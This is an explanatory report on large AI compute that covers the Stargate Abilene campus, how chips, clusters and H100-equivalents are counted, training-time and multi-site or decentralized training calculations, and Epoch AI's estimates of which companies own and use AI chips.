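# Where large-scale AI compute is located, who controls it, and how much outsiders can see of its use

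## Chips, clusters, data centers and clouds: the basic terms

AI compute is the arithmetic that specialized chips perform to create and run AI models. "Compute" can mean either the capacity of a set of chips or the amount of arithmetic a particular job takes. The leading companies use hundreds of thousands of these chips and house them in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Governments and researchers pay attention to compute because it is the most physical part of AI development. While a finished model is a file that fits on a few disks, the chips used to produce it need a site, a power supply, a seller and a buyer.

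### One campus, several companies

OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the program through which OpenAI and its partners build data centers. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 there, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In November 2026 Oracle, the software and cloud company, described the campus as nearly complete, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. OpenAI does not own the chips in Abilene or run the buildings.

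Crusoe, a data center developer, runs the buildings. A $3.4 billion joint venture between Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, funded the first two (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe was to design, build and operate the site, and its announcement described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". The Decoder, a technology news site, later identified the tenant as Oracle, which had signed a 15-year lease. By May 2025 the venture had grown to $15 billion and eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for the site, according to TechSpot, and sells OpenAI the use of them as a cloud service. Crusoe also built a 300-megawatt gas plant on the campus to supplement a limited grid supply, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026).

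In discussions of AI compute, the "owner" is normally the company that holds title to the chips, which in Abilene is Oracle. The operator runs the building, and the user is the company whose jobs run on the chips. News reports often use "owner" differently. In one quoted by the commentator M.G. Siegler, "the site's owners" are Crusoe and Blue Owl, while Oracle buys the chips and leases the computing power to OpenAI. One company can fill all these roles, as Google does when it trains its own models on its own chips in its own data centers.

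The cloud company does not always own the chips either. Most of the growth in Oracle's order backlog in two recent quarters came from large AI contracts in which the customer either paid in advance for the chips or bought them and supplied them for Oracle to run. The prepaid and customer-supplied portions of these contracts totaled $75 billion.

Crusoe is putting up two more buildings for Microsoft next to OpenAI's in Abilene. OpenAI had considered expanding onto the same land but decided against it, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centers, lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips planned there and "Microsoft (likely)" as their user. The user is inferred from ownership, which is uncertain because one company can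 own chips that another uses, as is the case with Abilene's other tenant.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once, mainly the multiplications and additions used in neural networks. Most are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for computer graphics. Google has its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium.

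Chip counts can be ambiguous because Nvidia sells GPUs in nested packages. A B200 is a single GPU, a GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200s, and a GB200 NVL72 is a server system containing 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In 2025, Crusoe announced that each building in Abilene would operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". This probably means 50,000 individual GPUs, which is how Epoch AI's *Methodology* says people in the industry usually use such phrases. Taken literally, the announcement would mean 3.6 million GPUs per building. One building's computing equipment can draw about 103 megawatts, which would leave less than 30 watts for each GPU, while a chip of this class needs around a thousand.

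A cluster is a set of chips joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. In Oracle's current systems, a very fast Nvidia link joins the 72 GPUs in each rack, and a wider network joins the racks. Without a network, the chips are a collection of small computers that can answer many separate requests but cannot train one large model.

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), house chips specialized for AI, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together, so a data center can contain several clusters. A cluster can also be larger than a data center. Oracle (2025) described the network design it uses in Abilene as one that connects GPUs across multiple data centers. Deciding where a site ends takes some judgment. O'Brien treats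 OpenAI's eight buildings in Abilene and Microsoft's two as one 2.1-gigawatt complex, while Epoch AI lists two data centers.

Power figures also need to be labeled as IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power includes cooling and other overhead, and is usually 20 to 50% higher. Epoch AI puts the IT power of a building in Abilene at 103 megawatts and its facility power at 147 megawatts. Both figures describe capacity. A data center typically draws 60 to 80% of its capacity on average, because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

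### Providers and customers

Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. This report includes Oracle. Together these companies own most of the world's AI compute. A compute provider is any company that lets others use its chips, usually through a cloud service that customers pay to use over the internet. Most hyperscalers are compute providers, but Meta has no cloud division and rents compute from other companies. Many smaller companies are also compute providers, including "neoclouds", which are younger firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips as their main business.

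A rental can involve more than two parties. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so there are two providers between the chips and the company whose job runs on them.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, presumably uses mostly Google's chips, but Google also uses those chips for its other products and its cloud customers. The size of a company's chip stock is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its AI lab can use.

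### Training, inference and other work

A workload is a job that runs on the chips. The two kinds that matter most are training and inference.

Training produces a model, which consists of parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine the output for a given input. To train a language model, engineers have it predict the next piece of a text, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The chips repeat these steps over an enormous quantity of text. In a large run, engineers split the work across many chips, which must repeatedly combine their results, so a slow network would leave them idle.

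Inference is using the finished model to produce output, such as an answer from ChatGPT. A single request needs only a small group of chips, but a popular product receives so many requests at once that serving the model can also fill a data center.

The same hardware can do both kinds of work. According to a joint announcement in Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*, OpenAI has "trained and served" GPT-6 Astra in Abilene on more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. AI chips have many other uses. Developers run experiments on them, and Meta and Google use them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some of these recommendation systems are now built on large models of the same general type as those behind chatbots.

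### Measuring compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the total computation in a training run, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. The industry often writes the rate as "FLOPS", with a capital S, which is easy to mistake for a number of operations.

The number of operations a chip performs per second depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, which can be 16, 8 or fewer. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip process them faster. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a standard for comparison, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, while inference more often uses 4-bit ones.

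Sparsity can double a chip's quoted speed again. Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers in a calculation are zero, in a pattern the hardware recognizes. Nvidia's data sheets normally list the speed with this shortcut, which is twice the rate that applies to most real work. The H100's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and the peak without sparsity is half that, 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

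The H100-equivalent, or H100e, builds on this number. It states how many H100s would match a set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. One building in Abilene holds 50,000 B200s, which count as about 127,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 per chip. For chips that cannot work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit rate. The unit makes different chips comparable, but it measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory and network speed, so two sites with the same H100e may take quite different times to do the same job.

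Suppliers' own figures show why a common unit is useful. Oracle advertised a peak of up to 16 zettaFLOPS, or 1.6 × 10²² operations per second, for "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs on the network design behind Abilene. Even with a million GPUs, each would have to perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second to reach that peak, more than three times the 8-bit peak of a B200 without sparsity. The figure most likely relies on number formats shorter than 8 bits, on sparsity, or on both.

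### How long a training run takes

In practice, chips run below their peak rates because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves. Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 H100e, achieves 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, and wants to do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

- Peak rate: 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
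- Achieved rate: 0.4 × 1.98 × 10²⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Duration: 10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

With 16-bit numbers the peak is half as high, and the same run takes about 29 days. Doubling the number of chips halves the time if utilization doesn't fall.

"Utilization" has another meaning in business reports. On Oracle's earnings call in September 2026, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company's GPU utilization was 97.9%, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. He immediately turned to contract renewals, so he probably meant the share of GPUs that customers were renting. A customer can rent a chip around the clock and still use only 40% of its peak arithmetic capacity. Using 97.9% in the calculation above would give six days instead of fifteen.

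The calculation also shows that a chip count alone does not give the size of a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasted, how well it used the chips and in what number format. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At about 2.5 H100e per GPU, 100,000 GPUs equal about 250,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days, about 5 × 10²⁶ in a month and about 1.6 × 10²⁷ in three months.

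### Four questions

One can ask four questions about any large group of AI chips: where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, and for what. Each question is harder to answer from outside than the one before.

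## Why the largest training clusters are built in a few places

The chips in a large training run exchange data at every step, and they can do this much faster within one site than between distant ones. This is the main technical reason developers put so many in one place. Electricity is the main limit on how large a site can grow, and the cost limits who can build one.

### A training step on many chips

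In the most common arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The group measures the model's error on that share and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives how far and in which direction to adjust each parameter. The groups then exchange and average their gradients, and each group applies the average to its copy before the next step begins, which keeps the copies identical.

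No group can start the next step until the gradients from every group have been averaged. All the chips therefore wait for the slowest one, and a single broken chip can stop the run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters with this failure rate, a deliberately harsh one. When every failure stopped the run, 150,000 chips spent 72% of their time on useful work, and 1.2 million chips spent only 27%. Letting the run continue on the remaining chips raised the figures to 88% and 58%.

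Exchanging gradients between sites also takes time. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters at two sites, with a full copy at each and a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between them. The gradient takes up 2 bytes per parameter.

- Size of the gradient: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits
- Time to send it: 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

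If the computing part of each step takes one second, the chips sit idle for 160 seconds per step. Steps can also last longer, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates 6.2 seconds per step for a training run of Meta's Llama model. With steps of that length, the run in the example would still take about 27 times as long as it would with an instant exchange.

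More sites make the wait longer. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) gives a common approximation for the time an exchange takes:

time = 2 × (K − 1) ÷ K × (size of the gradient ÷ bandwidth)

K is the number of participating sites. With two sites, the first factor is 1 and the result is the 160 seconds above. With eight sites, the result is 280 seconds, and it approaches 320 seconds as the number of sites grows.

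The same exchange is easy inside a data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the total outside bandwidth of one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs as 28.8 terabits per second, which is 288 times the bandwidth in the example, and a large cluster has thousands of racks. The chips also need fast links because a trillion parameters do not fit in the memory of one GPU. Engineers split each copy of the model over many chips, which pass intermediate results to each other many times within a single step. Developers can consider long-distance links for the exchange between copies, but the chips that share one copy normally have to stay close together.

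Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, even at a single site, moving data would start to hold back training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though developers might get past this by processing much more text in each step.

### Power, building time and money

In the United States, a data center's grid connection of 200 megawatts or more can take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites are built much faster, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI (2025) reported that even gigawatt-scale sites can be built in two years or less. A company that waited for the grid could therefore leave finished buildings idle for more than two years.

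Many builders therefore start with their own generators. The Colossus data center in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The gas plant in Abilene serves a similar purpose. Larger sites are harder to power this way because gigawatts of gas generation need a large pipeline. When Epoch AI looked into this, it knew of no AI data center with plans for more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

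Few places can supply that much power from the grid either. John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". A company that has found such a site, with its permits, substation and construction crews, has good reason to keep adding buildings there, because starting again elsewhere means dealing with another utility and permitting authority. Companies therefore tend to expand a small number of big sites until they can't get more power there, and then they have to spread out.

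Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Of the $38 billion, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the Abilene campus, with 824 megawatts of IT power, would cost about $31 billion. This estimate uses one price per watt for all sites, but actual prices depend on the chips, the buyer's discount, local wages and taxes.

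The price of a large cluster explains why so few companies own one, but not why the chips are in one place, because ten small sites cost roughly as much per gigawatt as one big site in this model. Delays are also expensive, because about two thirds of the money goes into equipment that earns nothing while it is idle.

### How fast the largest sites have grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed public account of this growth. The researchers used company announcements, existing lists and web searches to collect data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. They measured growth using the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

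The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed about equally, each adding a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware cost and power needs both doubled roughly every year. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power need of 300 megawatts. Summit, a US government machine that had the most chips in early 2019, had 27,648 and used 13 megawatts.

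Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but about half of the systems used in the 25 largest known training runs. Its growth rates for the leading systems are therefore more reliable than any total. The United States had about three quarters of the performance in the dataset, and companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

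If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, need nine gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware. Pilz and colleagues considered power the most likely obstacle. So far, growth has been faster than their trend. If power had doubled every year from 300 megawatts, it would have reached about 950 megawatts by the end of November 2026. By then, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, had 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites at that date begins as follows.

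| Data center | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. The five sites have 28% of the IT power of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks. In early December, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79%. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the five sites have about an eighth of the world total. So most AI chips are outside these five sites,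 although these sites are where one company can assemble the most chips for a single job.

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year, according to a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The trend is based on ten successive records, from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus. To test how much errors in the estimates could matter, Epoch AI varied the data at random a thousand times, and most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. That range includes the 2.5-fold annual growth found by Pilz and colleagues, who also measured performance in a different number format, so the two studies do not establish that growth has sped up.

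Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. The record for compute has grown faster, which implies that compute per watt at the record sites has improved by about 1.4 times a year.

Epoch AI expected no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, could each reach about 3.5 million H100e around the start of 2028. These forecasts rely on building plans, which often slip. Estimates of existing sites also change. In June, Epoch AI had estimated that Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million H100e from July.

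These records are for sites, and a cluster can be smaller or larger than a site.

### Training across several campuses

The developer in the example chose a slow link, at 100 Gbit/s. A company can lay its own fiber, which costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI reached this conclusion for a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

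The sites form a ring of 4,800 kilometers. The run trains a model of 72 trillion parameters and processes the text for each step in just under five seconds. Epoch AI limited each exchange of gradients between sites to a quarter of a second, so that a 100-day run would grow by at most five days. Light takes about 24 milliseconds of that time to travel the length of the ring through fiber. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires a link of six petabits per second, 60,000 times the bandwidth in the earlier example. At that speed, the two terabytes in that example would take less than three milliseconds to send. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers.

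Developers have already split training across data centers on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI sites so they can train models together. In June 2026, Epoch AI described multi-campus clusters as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

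Companies have reasons to prefer one campus over several linked ones. Long links can fail and make the software more complicated, and fiber across state lines needs many permits. A new training method might also need faster communication than the links allow, whereas a single campus can run any method that works across several. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to expand single sites as far as the power supply permits and to connect sites mainly for training runs of around ten gigawatts. If that is right, a power shortage at any one site will affect where developers put their chips more than how many they can use.

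Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to split between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. One site can produce answers while another adjusts the parameters, and only the new parameters have to be sent to the first site. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test of this between two data centers, with a 200 Gbit/s connection for each machine. With an existing transfer method, the GPUs that produced answers spent 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step waiting for new parameters. A better method shortened the step to 60 seconds.

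### Synchronizing every few hundred steps

Developers can also reduce how often the sites communicate. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, such as 500, without contacting the others. Each site then subtracts its current parameters from those it started with. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared starting point, and continue training from there.

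In the example with the trillion-parameter model, this changes the result as follows.

- Exchange after every step: 500 × (1 + 160) seconds = 80,500 seconds, or about 22 hours
- Exchange once every 500 steps: 500 + 160 seconds = 660 seconds, or 11 minutes

The chips still sit idle about a quarter of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, removes most of this wait by sending the parameters in small portions while training continues. Spreading the two terabytes over the whole 500 seconds takes an average of only 32 Gbit/s. Streaming DiLoCo also shortens each number to 4 bits, which would cut the required bandwidth to a quarter of that, or 8 Gbit/s.

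Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) removes this wait. A coordinating program collects updates from the sites that are ready, gives the others a short grace period, and leaves out any that have failed. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, dividing them into eight independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 58% to 88%. The paper also reports a training run of a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed.

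These methods are not equivalent to ordinary training because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the evidence on how much this hurts performance is mixed. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo did better than ordinary training for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters while cutting communication more than a hundredfold. But according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), results from the same research imply that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern held up to 10,000 participants, training would need about six times as much compute for the same result, though nobody has tested anything close to that number. The method looks better suited to a company with a handful of large campuses than to thousands of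 volunteers.

### The largest runs over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have nevertheless trained models this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes their projects from hyperscalers' multi-site clusters because the projects use ordinary internet connections and chips with many owners.

The largest well-documented example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) by participants who each had at least eight B200 GPUs (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with the hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system scored and rewarded each contribution. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 largest, shortened to 2 bits each, and kept the rest to add to the next update, which made each update more than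 146 times smaller. If the same compression worked for a trillion-parameter model, an update would cross the 100 Gbit/s link in a little over two seconds.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

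Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much. Under the assumptions of the first section, GPT-6 Astra would have reached Grok 4's total in about a month. The difference in hardware is similar. The run had about 20 participants with eight GPUs each, or about 160 GPUs, while OpenAI used more than 100,000.

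Later projects have not clearly narrowed this gap. In April 2026, the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter training run, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz. In August it finished a 10-billion-parameter model. *Teutonic-I 10B*, by dendriteholdings, describes that model as the product of a contest in which participants took turns improving the best version so far. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, published by TAO Daily, a site that covers the same cryptocurrency network, reports a run with 100 billion parameters. Even if that report is accurate, a model of that size would need more than 800 trillion training tokens, over 700 times as many as Covenant-72B used, to match Grok 4's training compute.

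These projects may be limited by how many chips they can gather rather than by bandwidth. Epoch AI judged frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubted that anyone could assemble enough chips for it this decade. At the end of 2025, the compute used in internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. However, Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had counted in 2025.

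Two older networks suggest how much computing power volunteers could supply. Folding@home, which used donated computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data center, but its owners earn money by running it. A training network would have to offer them a similar return and compete with frontier developers for the same chips.

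## Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. None of them publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on what chip makers tell their investors. Estimating who uses the chips is harder, because some developers rent their chips, and Google and Meta don't say how many of their chips their AI labs use.

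### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the maker's revenue and average prices, and then estimates how many went to each buyer. Nvidia's chips take the most work because Nvidia sells many of them through server manufacturers, so a list of its direct customers would not show where the chips end up.

Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50%. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for a group that also includes Meta.

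Analysts' estimates help divide these totals among companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, about twice as many as any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of estimates and converted them into shares of data center revenue.

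These estimates, from 2024 and early 2025, attribute a combined 37% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four cloud companies' total would be below 45%, but Nvidia later reported about 50%. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimates of the 2025 shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle.

It used capital expenditure, the money a company spends on buildings and equipment, to adjust Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had still been 11% in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen that year. This is unlikely, because AI was presumably the reason Meta's spending was growing so fast. A share of about 13% is more plausible.

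| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Adjusted share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers have a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by this factor:

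factor = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06.

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch AI attributes every TPU made through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, because it knows of no significant deliveries to other owners in that period. This rule no longer works for TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth and could own 10 to 20% of those made in 2026.

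Epoch AI used electrical power to estimate how many chips CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has. The company disclosed both its GPU count and power capacity for the end of 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only power, which reached 850 megawatts, so Epoch AI inferred the number of GPUs from the power each type needs and the mix Nvidia was selling. Including chips not yet installed, CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

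### Weak points in the method

The 2025 shares matter most because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, but Epoch AI had no new estimates from analysts for them.

Oracle's share is especially uncertain because the only analyst estimate behind it is Omdia's count of 125,000 chips in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI compared Oracle's capital expenditure of about $35 billion with Meta's $72 billion, then raised Oracle's share somewhat because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital expenditure on computing equipment. The result implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025 and that about half went to Abilene. That proportion is plausible for Oracle's largest project of the year, but this is only a rough check.

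Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google the same Nvidia share in 2025, although either might have bought fewer Nvidia chips as it made more of its own. It assumes that Meta bought about half of the main AI chips from AMD, a smaller GPU maker, in 2025, with a range of 30 to 60%. About a quarter of all Nvidia compute has no named owner, and much of it probably belongs to the dozens of smaller neoclouds.

The figures also count chips sold, many of which are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer. It can then take weeks or months for the chips to start running in a data center.

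New disclosures can change the estimates a lot. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the higher number from the data centers Amazon was building for Anthropic, and revised it after considering Amazon's own volume figures.

### The largest owners

The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google had only about 1.2 million H100e in Nvidia chips, fewer than Meta's 1.8 million. Google's lead therefore depends on the conversion to H100e, which Epoch AI considers most accurate for training.

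Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. This leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI gives lower figures for the hyperscalers' share on some of its other pages. A newsletter post puts it at about two thirds, probably because of an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15. Its model had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which added about a million H100e to a world total of about 20 million. If the hyperscalers owned 14.2 million H100e, they had 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million. The figure in Epoch AI's methodology, around 60%, is lower because it covers only Nvidia chips and leaves out TPUs and Trainium.

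### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whether or not the chips were in use. Each estimate is a range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Developer | Compute (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
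|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Capacity of its data centers |

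OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion into chips, which assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of GPUs as Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices and gave 1.64 million H100e. This second estimate makes the OpenAI figure one of the firmest in the table.

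SpaceXAI's figure is also fairly reliable because the company has described Colossus and Colossus 2 in detail. The figure in the documentation is now 635,000 H100e, with some allowance for the chance that an expansion of Colossus 2 was already partly running.

The figure for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, though Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year, or because the many Trainium chips and TPUs it uses cost less. The estimate also has some independent support. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

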